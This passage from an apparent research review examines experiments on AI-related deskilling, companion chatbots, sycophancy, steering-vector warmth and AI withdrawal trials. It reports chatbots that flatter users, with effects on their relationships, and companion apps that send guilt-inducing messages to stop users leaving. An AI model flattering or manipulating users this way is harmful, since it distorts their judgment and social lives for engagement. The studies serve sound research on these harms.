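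The extra skipping could explain at most about half of the gap in each experiment. In the improved version, even if people could have solved every additional problem they skipped, that would account for only three of the six missing points. People who have just lost a helper and will be paid anyway may not try the last three fraction problems. This loss of effort matters if it lasts, but Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and can't say whether it would persist until the next day. They cite a trial by André Barcaui that found lasting losses among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework.

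In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% among people who had asked for hints or clarification and 77% in the group without AI. People who had the assistant but said they hadn't used it solved 89%. The assistant can't have taught them much, so they were presumably better at fractions or more determined. People who asked for hints could have differed from those who asked for answers in the same way, even though the groups had similar scores on the first test.

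If the figures are taken at face value, the answer-seekers account for the whole gap. They made up 61% of the AI group and scored 12 points below the group without AI, which lowers the AI group's average by about 7 points. The hint-seekers barely change that average, and the people who didn't use the assistant raise it by more than a point, which leaves the observed gap of 6 points.

These experiments don't separate the effect of the chat from the effect of the answers it contained. Liu and colleagues came close in their second experiment, where the group without AI also had a sidebar, but it showed solutions to the opening test. If a third group had seen solutions to the practice problems there, comparing it with the AI group would have shown whether having to ask for an answer matters.

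Cheating is another problem for these online experiments. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and explicit warnings only reduced this to about 25%. They then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use outside help during the final problems. Cheating by the group without AI would have overstated the gap between the groups, and cheating by the AI group would have understated it.

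### Detection software in colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. The detection software mentioned earlier draws a box around anything suspicious in the video. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

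Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after, when the same doctors were using it for other patients. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

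If the software caused this, deskilling can happen without a chat, although a chat might still add to it in other kinds of work. One plausible explanation is that doctors get used to waiting for the box and search the screen less. In an earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when such software was switched on.

It is uncertain whether the software caused the drop, because Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors who never received it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that a general trend, a change in the patients or the season could also explain the result. ICT&health's *AI "assistance" during colonoscopy may impair endoscopist skills* reports that the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the software switched on, compared with 28.4% before they had it. Their skills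 may have declined so far that the AI only partly made up for it. Or the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas, which would explain some of the apparent loss of skill.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of detection software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group.

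The two results can be reconciled. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the AI. The experienced Norwegians also detected no more with the software than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to rely on it.

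The Norwegian trial was not precise enough to rule out a worrying loss either. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall of roughly five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had, on average, well over a year to gain experience between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations after they stopped using the software.

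### Losing a skill and never gaining it

The experiments provide much better evidence that people fail to gain skills when they use AI than that they lose skills they already had. Let B be a person's unaided score at the start, A(tool) their unaided score after a period with the tool, and A(none) the unaided score they would have had after the same period without it.

- She has lost a skill if A(tool) < B.
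- She has failed to gain one if A(tool) < A(none), even though A(tool) may be higher than B.

Suppose a pupil scores 50 on a test, then 60 after a month with a chatbot, and would have scored 70 by practising alone (these scores are invented). She may be pleased with her progress, but she is ten points behind where she could have been. A before-and-after study without a comparison group would record only her ten-point gain.

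Shen and Tamkin's programmers failed to gain a skill rather than losing one, since none of them had used Trio before. Bastani and colleagues' main result also concerns a failure to gain skill, because it compares pupils with other pupils who were learning the same material. Random assignment makes both results fairly trustworthy.

The adults in Liu and colleagues' study could already solve some fraction problems. Among those who used AI for answers, the share of problems solved fell by 11 percentage points from the opening test to the end, while the group without AI scored about the same both times. People are unlikely to forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes, so less effort and missed practice are likelier explanations.

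Only the two colonoscopy studies follow experts long enough to look for the loss of an established skill. Their results disagree, and neither study had a comparison group working without AI over the same period. The manager who can no longer start a difficult email has also lost a skill, so there is weaker evidence for that story than for the one about a pupil who never learns to write an essay.

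AI need not prevent beginners from gaining a skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors whose initial training included detection software did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors with conventional training. The study had only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. If the effect is real, one reason may be that the software points out what a beginner has overlooked but leaves her to examine it and decide what to do. A pupil who gets a finished essay from a chatbot has much less left to do.

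### Form, answers and delegation

None of these experiments shows that the chat form makes people worse at working alone, because none compared practice with a chat to practice with the same words on a page. The best-supported cause of the harm is that the chatbot gives people the answers. When Bastani and colleagues tested a chatbot that didn't give away answers, most of the harm disappeared, even though people were still using a chat.

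Delegation explains more of the cases, but the evidence for it is weaker in each. It fits the people who read Google's summary, the programmers who handed over their code, and perhaps the Polish doctors. Of these groups, only the programmers were chatting with an AI. Delegation is closely related to answer-giving, since people can hand work over only if the tool offers finished work.

Some evidence supports the earlier suggestion that a free-text box makes delegation easier. According to FutureEd's account of the mathematics-platform records mentioned earlier, scores on supervised word problems fell from about 80% to 60% after ChatGPT's release, while scores on graphing problems did not fall. Students can paste a word problem into a chat box, but a graphing exercise is harder to hand over. We would expect this pattern if convenience determines which skills students stop practising, although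 nobody assigned students to use ChatGPT and schools were changing in other ways during those years.

To measure this directly, researchers could give three groups of pupils the same model as a chat, a button marked "solve" or a page of worked solutions. Pupils would use it however they liked for a month while researchers recorded how much work they handed over to it. They would then take a test without it. If the button group scored lower than the chat group, having to write a question may have helped the chat group.

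## Randomised trials of chatbot use: attachment, reliance and loneliness

People can get used to having a chatbot solve fraction problems for them within fifteen minutes, but attachment takes longer to form. To study it, researchers assign people to regular chatbot conversations over several weeks and repeatedly ask them how they feel. They assign people at random so that lonely people can't choose the chatbot group themselves.

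Most of these trials measured either an access effect or a content effect. None compared chatting with reading the same words on a page, so their evidence on the chat form is again indirect.

### A chatbot, a word game, a diary or a stranger

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They checked participation with time-stamped screenshots, and 155 people finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a scale covering friendships, family and belonging), or in how much they thought the daily task had helped or harmed their relationships. The trial measured the effect of access to a companion chatbot compared with another solitary pastime that involves typing.

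The groups did differ in how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to. After a week the chatbot users averaged 1.95 out of 5 and the game players 1.46. The gap was similar after two weeks and had gone by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a stronger desire to connect with other people, but the three questions don't mention people. Someone who agrees that she wants company might ring a friend or open Replika, so it is hard to say whether the difference was good for the chatbot users.

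Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Fourteen of the chatbot users (22%) had kept using Replika after the study ended, and six were still using it. Among the game players, 40 (62%) had kept playing Wordle, and 26 were still playing. Most people evidently did not form a lasting habit of using Replika in three weeks, although Wordle is a demanding comparison because it offers one puzzle a day, which suits a daily habit.

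People who saw more of a mind in Replika also reported that it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better, but their scores on the social health scale showed no such pattern. People who attributed a mind to the word games also reported larger effects from the games, so some of the link probably comes from people who give high ratings to everything. People who wanted company more at the start tended to see more of a mind in the chatbot (a correlation of 0.40), but those who were lonelier at the start did not (0.03).

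Texting with a chatbot eased loneliness less than texting with a stranger in a trial of 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia (UBC), described in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025). For two weeks, students texted daily with a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted daily with a randomly chosen fellow student, or wrote a brief journal entry. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted another student and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, but this didn't make them less lonely two weeks later, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

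Both texting groups used the same app and sent eight to ten messages a day, so the form was much the same, and it reduced loneliness when another student typed the replies. Sam even expressed more empathy than the human partners. Li suspects that students missed the chance to give support, since they showed Sam less empathy than they showed each other. A simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that a third of the human pairs exchanged contact details, and that the pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they began. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), raises the same problem and adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations.

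A student who texts Sam instead of a classmate gives up most of that 9% reduction, but one who would otherwise text nobody loses nothing and may feel a bit better in the evening. The trial gives evidence on both cases, but it doesn't show which choice students make when nobody assigns them a partner. Most of these students weren't very lonely to begin with, which left little room for improvement. UBC cautions in its account that the trial does not show that chatbots make people lonelier.

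Experiments by De Freitas and others had more favourable results. Talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube, journaling or talking to a task-oriented AI assistant. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not accumulate. This is compatible with the UBC result if the relief wears off quickly, because people would then report it straight after a chat but not on day 15.

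A six-week trial fits less well. In it, students with a wellness chatbot became less lonely than students without one. But being given anything to do may lift people's spirits for a while, which is why the UBC researchers had their third group keep a journal. Guingrich and Graziano also summarise a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, in which 89 people used ordinary chatbots to talk about their feelings and 60 carried on as usual. The chatbot users became more attached to their chatbots but not more dependent on them, and increasingly said they liked spending time with other people.

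### The same chat, with and without flattery

Researchers can give everyone a chatbot and change only how it responds. This avoids comparing a chatbot with a diary or a stranger, which differ from it in many ways at once. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people spend eight rounds of conversation with GPT-4o discussing a real quarrel from their past. They told the model to treat some people's actions as justified and others' as unjustified.

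People who got the flattering version were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. They also trusted it more, rated themselves as more in the right by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

This overstates the effect of flattery, because the comparison group talked to a chatbot that condemned their behaviour, and few people would want to return to one like that. Wanting to return after one session is also much weaker than the dependence claimed in the paper's title.

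In another experiment, 804 people read about somebody else's quarrel and a single AI reply to it. The flattering reply again made them 13% more willing to return to the AI, and it moved their sense of being in the right by about two points, so flattery can evidently affect people without a conversation. This doesn't show that reading is more dangerous than chatting, because people may change their minds more easily about a stranger's quarrel than about their own.

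*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested flattery for longer and against a fairer comparison. The three-week trial had 1,364 American participants. One group used no AI, and the others had twelve conversations about personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. For the neutral version, the researchers ran each reply through the model a second time to remove any leftover praise.

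People in the neutral group preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to the chatbot. In the flattering group, this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations). That group was also less satisfied with its real-world social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 (0.20 standard deviations). Assuming roughly bell-shaped scores, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the flattering group about 56% of the time.

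The flattered users spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and felt about as well understood by them, but they were less satisfied with that time. Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. The neutral group felt better understood by humans than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points in the flattered group. A smaller gap went with lower satisfaction, but this is a correlation, because researchers can't randomly assign how well understood people feel.

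A single conversation seems to have a similar effect. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a flattering or neutral chatbot, then imagined raising it with someone close to them. After the flattering version, they expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough (0.26). Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether flattery makes people blame the other person in a conflict, which could explain the lower satisfaction. An experiment with 1,099 people found no such effect after one conversation.

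The three-week result is ambiguous because the main comparisons are between the flattering and neutral chatbots, and the group without AI completed only the first and last surveys. The gap could have arisen because flattery made people a little less happy with their friends, or because the neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives on their problems, made them a little happier with them.

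Flattery is also easy to detect in text. Cheng and colleagues scored replies from 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The flattering model in their live experiment endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do. A high flattery score therefore gives testers some experimental grounds to expect an effect on users. Most output-level evaluations lack this link between scores and effects.

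### Chatbots that seek a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that varied a chatbot's friendliness in finer steps. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to the language model Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday.

The researchers controlled the model's behaviour with a steering vector, a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to some trait. They replaced the activity h at some point in the model with h + λv, where v is the vector. At λ = +1 the model was very warm, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it behaved as usual. A person can talk a model out of a written instruction more easily than out of this kind of change.

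The table compares all the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) with all the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0).

| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it and connected to it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
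| Reliance, such as acting on its advice | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

People found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Meanwhile, the difference in sadness at the end of conversations grew. Kirk and colleagues compare this with addiction, in which people may go on wanting something they enjoy less and less.

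The researchers classified 23% of participants as showing this pattern. That figure means little by itself, because sorting people by whether two noisy trends go up or down could put about a quarter of them in each of the four groups by chance. The difference between chatbot versions is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When people with a relationship-seeking chatbot also discussed emotional topics, it was one more for every 11.

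Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, around λ = 0.5, and was lower at λ = 1, where the model's displays of emotion may have put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 behaved like their model at λ = 0.28, below that peak. Toning down an extremely warm model could make users more attached to it, yet a grader that penalised warmth would score the change as an improvement. The grader would avoid this mistake only if its rule reflected how people respond to different amounts of warmth.

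Some companion apps go further and try to stop people from leaving. De Freitas describes an audit of five major platforms, all of which used manipulative messages when users tried to end a conversation. Some messages made the user feel guilty for neglecting the companion, and others implied that the user needed its permission to go. A competent grader of AI outputs would fail such messages, which significantly increased engagement in an experiment with ordinary adults.

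### What the different versions have in common

In the experiments by Cheng, Ibrahim and Kirk and their colleagues, all participants except Cheng's readers chatted with the AI, whichever version they were given, and their responses changed with its behaviour. This is good evidence that content matters and that developers can reduce some of the harm by retraining their models. But the experiments provide little evidence about how much harm the chat form does.

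A simple model shows why. Suppose a person's attachment score is b + f + g(c), where b is her starting level, f is whatever any chat adds, and g(c) depends on what the chatbot writes. The average difference between two groups with different chatbots is then

(b + f + g(c1)) − (b + f + g(c0)) = g(c1) − g(c0).

The term f cancels out, so its size doesn't affect the result. The model is also too simple if flattery works better in a chat than on a page, because part of the measured difference would then depend on the form too.

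The same problem arises when a trial finds no difference in outcomes. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking behaviour had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connection). The confidence interval for emotional health ran only from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so any extra harm from the warm versions compared with the cold ones was too small to matter much. But this comparison can't show whether both versions were harmless or equally harmful.

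To tell these apart, researchers need a group that doesn't chat. Kirk and colleagues had only a rough substitute, a separate study of 1,506 people who had one conversation and returned a month later. People who discussed emotional topics for a month ended up with about the same emotional health as this group (0.01 standard deviations apart), and people who discussed politics ended up with better emotional health. This suggests that a month of daily chat did little harm to the average person's emotional health. But the researchers didn't assign people to the two studies at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

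Critics of the chat form have a better case on attachment. Sadness at the end of conversations averaged above 40 out of 100, and was only about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot than with the relationship-avoiding ones. Even people with a fairly cold chatbot must therefore have reported a good deal of sadness. Sadness also rose by about two points a week across all the versions.

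This result gives some support to the prediction that plainly worded chats create attachment, but there are more ordinary explanations. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose a daily routine as well as a chatbot. People who had read a newspaper column every morning for a month might also be sorry when it stopped, and the trial had no such group for comparison.

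Kirk and colleagues added a test of behaviour because people's answers to questions about sadness may be unreliable. At the end of the study, participants could spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the chatbot. After a month, 44% did. The odds were 2.02 times as high as after a single conversation, which implies that about 28% said goodbye even then, perhaps out of politeness.

People also said goodbye relatively often to the coldest version, and 15.8% of those who did felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. Perhaps they had expected a kinder reply.

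### Voice, memory and time spent

Two trials varied features of the chat itself. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person was assigned one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (open-ended, impersonal or personal), which made nine groups. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

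The trial's voice and text conditions differ in form, although both are chats, while its conversation types differ mainly in content. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial can't measure the effect of having one. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether ChatGPT contributed to either change.

The revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports no significant effect of any assigned condition. The first version reported some advantages for voice after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. That adjustment can mislead, because if an engaging voice made people talk for longer, and talking for longer made them lonelier, comparing people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time would hide the harm. People who type for half an hour may also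 differ from people who talk for half an hour.

With about 327 people for each way of talking, the trial could reliably detect differences of about a fifth of a standard deviation, so a large effect of voice over four weeks is unlikely. This also counts somewhat against the idea that social presence drives dependence, since an engaging voice should strengthen that presence.

Memory made little difference either. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some participants a chatbot that could use their earlier conversations. Participants rated its memory at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the version without access. They saw it as slightly more of a friend, but memory did not make it significantly more engaging or likeable and had no effect on emotional or social health. Relationship-seeking chatbots seemed to participants to know them personally even without a record of earlier chats, so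 warm wording may already have much of the effect that memory would. Memory might matter more after a year, when the chatbot has more conversations to draw on.

The best-known finding from Fang and colleagues is that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, socialised less, and reported more emotional dependence and problematic use, whichever group they were in. Guingrich and Graziano point out that these links were small. They are also correlations, even though the trial was randomised, because Fang and colleagues assigned the kind of chat but let people decide how long to use it. A participant having a bad month might have talked to the chatbot more because of it.

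Researchers could test the effect of time by randomly encouraging some people to use a chatbot for longer. Let Z be 1 for people who get the encouragement and 0 for everyone else, let M be minutes of use, and let Y be loneliness. The effect of each extra minute, among people whom the encouragement influences, is then

(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[M | Z = 1] − E[M | Z = 0]).

For example, if encouragement raised use from 5 to 25 minutes a day and loneliness by 2 points, each extra daily minute would add 0.1 points. This calculation works only if the encouragement affects loneliness only through chatbot use, but a daily message from a friendly researcher might cheer people up by itself.

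### Assigned users and chosen use

The people assigned to use chatbots in these trials are not much like the people critics worry about most. Before the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 33% of participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily, or about 80 of 2,028 people. Even a serious effect on those 80 would barely change the average. Three of the trials tested whether some people were more susceptible and found little evidence that they were. Guingrich and Graziano found that participants with worse mental health, more loneliness or lower self-esteem did not report larger effects. Ibrahim and colleagues found that flattery did not have significantly stronger effects on people with weaker social networks, and Cheng and colleagues found the same for people with particular personality traits. But volunteers who complete three weeks of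 surveys are probably coping better than people in a crisis.

Random assignment also removes people's choice of chatbot, which may cause some of the harm. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try the flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Outside a trial, people might therefore end up using the version that makes their friends seem less satisfying. Offering a choice of personalities would not prevent this and might make it easier.

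Participants also spent a modest amount of time chatting. Ten minutes a day for 21 days adds up to three and a half hours, and participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues chatted for about that long at most. Few people would have to give up time with friends to fit this in. The lack of any effect on time spent with others is therefore reassuring about light use, but it is weak evidence about someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours every night.

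Small trials add to the uncertainty. Guingrich and Graziano's trial, which 155 people completed, could reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more. The effects of flattery over three weeks were less than half that size, so the trial would probably have missed effects that small.

Several of these trials used versions of GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, both from 2024, and developers have since trained newer models to discourage emotional reliance. The results on flattery and warmth should still apply to any model that behaves the same way, because the researchers set that behaviour themselves. Results for an ordinary chatbot, such as the ChatGPT that Fang and colleagues used, may go out of date sooner.

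Nearly all the outcomes are also self-reported. In the UBC trial, students knew whether they were texting a classmate or writing in a journal, and may have expected the classmate to help more. This is less of a problem in trials that vary only the chatbot's behaviour, because participants don't know what the other versions are like. Even there, someone who rates her friends lower after three weeks of flattery may treat them as she did before, or may have become less pleasant to be around. Researchers could find out which by asking the friends, who haven't talked to the chatbot, whether they have noticed any change.

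## What happens when the chatbot is taken away

Trials that give people a chatbot for a few weeks provide little evidence about people who have used one every day for two years. Researchers can't assign two years of use, but they can take the chatbot away from people who already use it. In a withdrawal experiment, they pay randomly chosen users to stop using a technology and compare them with users who carry on. The people who stop already have settled habits, which new users lack. The design will also still work when almost everyone has used AI.

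Stopping doesn't exactly undo the effects of starting, though. A woman who stopped asking her colleagues for advice after she began using a chatbot a year ago may not start again within two weeks, so a short break could understate the chatbot's effect on her. A break may also have its own appeal, like a holiday, which would fade over several months.

Economists have mostly used this design to study social media. In the largest such study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. Compared with people who left for only one week, emotional state improved by 0.060 standard deviations among those who left Facebook and 0.041 among those who left Instagram.

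### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, applied the design to chatbots. They randomly assigned 306 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and another 319 to do so for one day. All had used ChatGPT for at least fifteen minutes a day, and 84.4% used it mostly for productivity. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected. Zhao told the science writer Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, that earlier work had focused on companionship and had not settled how these more mundane uses affect people.

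A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. The researchers relied on participants to report using other assistants on their phones. Participants filled in five surveys and eleven short daily reports.

| Outcome | Effect of the longer break, in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
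| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| People met each day | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | 0.576 |

Emotional state and general psychological well-being did not change significantly, and the drop in loneliness was small. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen person from the two-week group would be less lonely than one from the one-day group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

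According to the paper's abstract, people spent more time socialising, but the average difference over the fortnight could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the gap between the groups widened from day to day. Zhao and colleagues had also considered that AI might have the opposite effect, by speeding up chores and leaving people more time for their friends. If AI does have that effect, it did not outweigh whatever was keeping these users away from other people.

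Two weeks after the break, 442 people answered another survey, and the two-week group was still less lonely, now by 0.16 standard deviations. That is higher than the first figure, but the margins of error overlap widely (roughly 0.01 to 0.19 for the first and 0.03 to 0.30 for the second), so the effect may not have grown. It is a bit puzzling that it lasted, because if ChatGPT had been replacing people's colleagues, their loneliness should have returned when ChatGPT did. The two-week group said they were using AI less than the other group, but the usage records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference. Perhaps some people in the two-week group had revived friendships that continued after the break.

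People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from the break. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI gradually becomes part of people's routines, which a trial of new users would miss. However, early adopters may differ from later ones in their jobs or temperament. Time spent on AI each day made no difference to the benefit. If a chatbot isolates people by using up their evenings or by answering questions they would have asked a friend, the heaviest daily users should have gained most from stopping. But participants estimated their own daily use, so this result isn't strong evidence against that explanation.

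### From fewer chats to less loneliness

Zhao and colleagues used a mediation analysis to examine whether the break reduced loneliness by bringing people into contact with others. They multiplied the break's effect on people's social lives after one week by the link between their social lives at that point and their loneliness at the end, adjusting for where each person started. The product was −0.025 standard deviations for time spent socialising (95% confidence interval −0.057 to −0.001) and −0.054 for satisfaction with social contact (−0.104 to −0.010). These are sizeable compared with the total effect of about −0.10, but they come from separate models and can't be added together.

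Random assignment supports only a. Nobody assigned people to see more of their friends, so b may reflect something else, such as the end of a busy spell at work that freed someone's evenings and cheered her up. Satisfaction with one's social life is also so close to loneliness that the explanation behind the larger of the two figures is nearly circular. Zhao and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

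They also asked the two-week group to describe in their own words how their social lives had changed, and used a language model to sort the answers. Of these, 42.3% reported little or no change, 41.5% an improvement, and 8.8% a worse or mixed experience. This is compatible with an average effect of 0.10, which could result from two fifths of people improving by 0.25 and the rest not changing. But the analysis covered only people who had taken the long break, so it can't show how many would have improved anyway, as some people's social lives do in any two weeks of early summer.

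Only 7.7% of answers mentioned turning to a person instead of AI, such as asking a relative for a recipe or brainstorming with a colleague. That is about 20 people, if everyone who finished the study answered. These answers suggest that AI had replaced some contact with other people, which is the displacement Zhao and colleagues have in mind. People may not notice this happening, but the direct evidence for it is thin. Slightly more answers (9.2%) mentioned free time or fewer distractions, which people might also gain by giving up something other than AI, such as a video game.

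### Whether chat caused the displacement

These results could all occur even if ChatGPT's answers were good. Someone who gets a good recipe from it has no reason to call her mother for one. An evaluation of the output would rightly pass the recipe but miss the lost phone call, and training the model to give better recipes might lead her to call even less often.

The experiment measures the effect of having access to a chatbot, so it can't show whether the conversational format is why people asked others for help less. A recipe app would also replace the call to her mother, as cookbooks presumably did. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that earlier technologies also let people manage alone, but think AI may extend the effect because it covers so many tasks. Critics of the chat form could answer that one product can cover all those tasks because it has a free-text box.

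People without AI assistants still had websites and manuals, so the experiment in effect compared a chatbot plus the web with the web alone. This is a little closer to comparing a chat with a web page than most of the longer trials came, and the result suggests that people turn to each other more when they have only the web. But a chatbot usually does more of the work than a web page does, so delegation could explain the difference just as well as the chat form.

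The button test suggested earlier for deskilling could also separate the two explanations here. If people who used the same model through buttons became as sociable as the people with no AI, the chat form would be the likely cause. If they stayed as lonely as the chatbot users, the likely cause would be delegation.

Fréget, Reshef and Senik found that a daily personal conversation with AI made French adults lonelier, so adding AI conversations seems to have the opposite effect to removing them. This result, too, does not separate the effect of the conversations' form from the effect of what the AI wrote in them.

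### Who stops, who leaves and who can guess the purpose

Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) offered American users hypothetical sums, chosen at random, to go without AI tools for a month. They estimate that half would accept about $11, but 12% of respondents turned down even the top offer of $500. So Zhao and colleagues' $80 for two weeks is generous to a typical user but too little for the people who value AI most. Some of those people are probably programmers who would lose far more than $80 in work. Others may be dependent on AI, and a withdrawal experiment with volunteers will tend to exclude them.

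The participants also knew whether they had given up AI for a day or two weeks. Someone who has read that chatbots isolate people, and who has to report every evening how many people she met, can guess what the researchers expect. She may adjust her answers to match, or she may actually go out more. Zhao and colleagues gave the comparison group a one-day break partly to make the study's purpose harder to guess, as Allcott and colleagues had done with their one-week break. People eager to please would probably have reported better moods as well, so it is somewhat reassuring that the participants didn't.

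The one-day break was also meant to keep dropout similar in the two groups, but it didn't. In the two-week group, 85.9% completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% in the one-day group, presumably because the two-week group had an $80 bonus at stake and the one-day group only $5.71. If the extra people who left the one-day group were those whose loneliness was falling, the two-week break would look better than it was.

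Of the people who would have stayed if dropout had been equal, about 14% left (11.7 of every 86). By a rough calculation, these extra leavers could account for the whole effect of 0.10 only if their loneliness fell by about 0.7 standard deviations more than that of the people who stayed (0.10 / 0.136). That seems unlikely, but a gap half as large would account for half the effect. Statistical corrections for dropout barely changed the estimate, though they can correct only for differences that the surveys measured.

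Zhao and colleagues designed the study to detect an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, three times the one they found. Their main analysis also departed from their preregistered plan, although a check closer to that plan gave similar estimates. The p-value was 0.028, so the finding needs repeating in a much larger sample. The true effect could also be bigger than the estimate, because about 19% of those who finished the two-week break had used AI at some point during it.

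Another reason to expect a bigger effect is that everyone around the participants still had AI. If a participant asked a colleague for help, the colleague could have told her to ask ChatGPT. Allcott and colleagues raise the same issue about social media, where the effects might differ if many users left at once. If a whole office gave up chatbots, its members might talk to each other much more than they would if only one of them quit.

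### Losing AI at work

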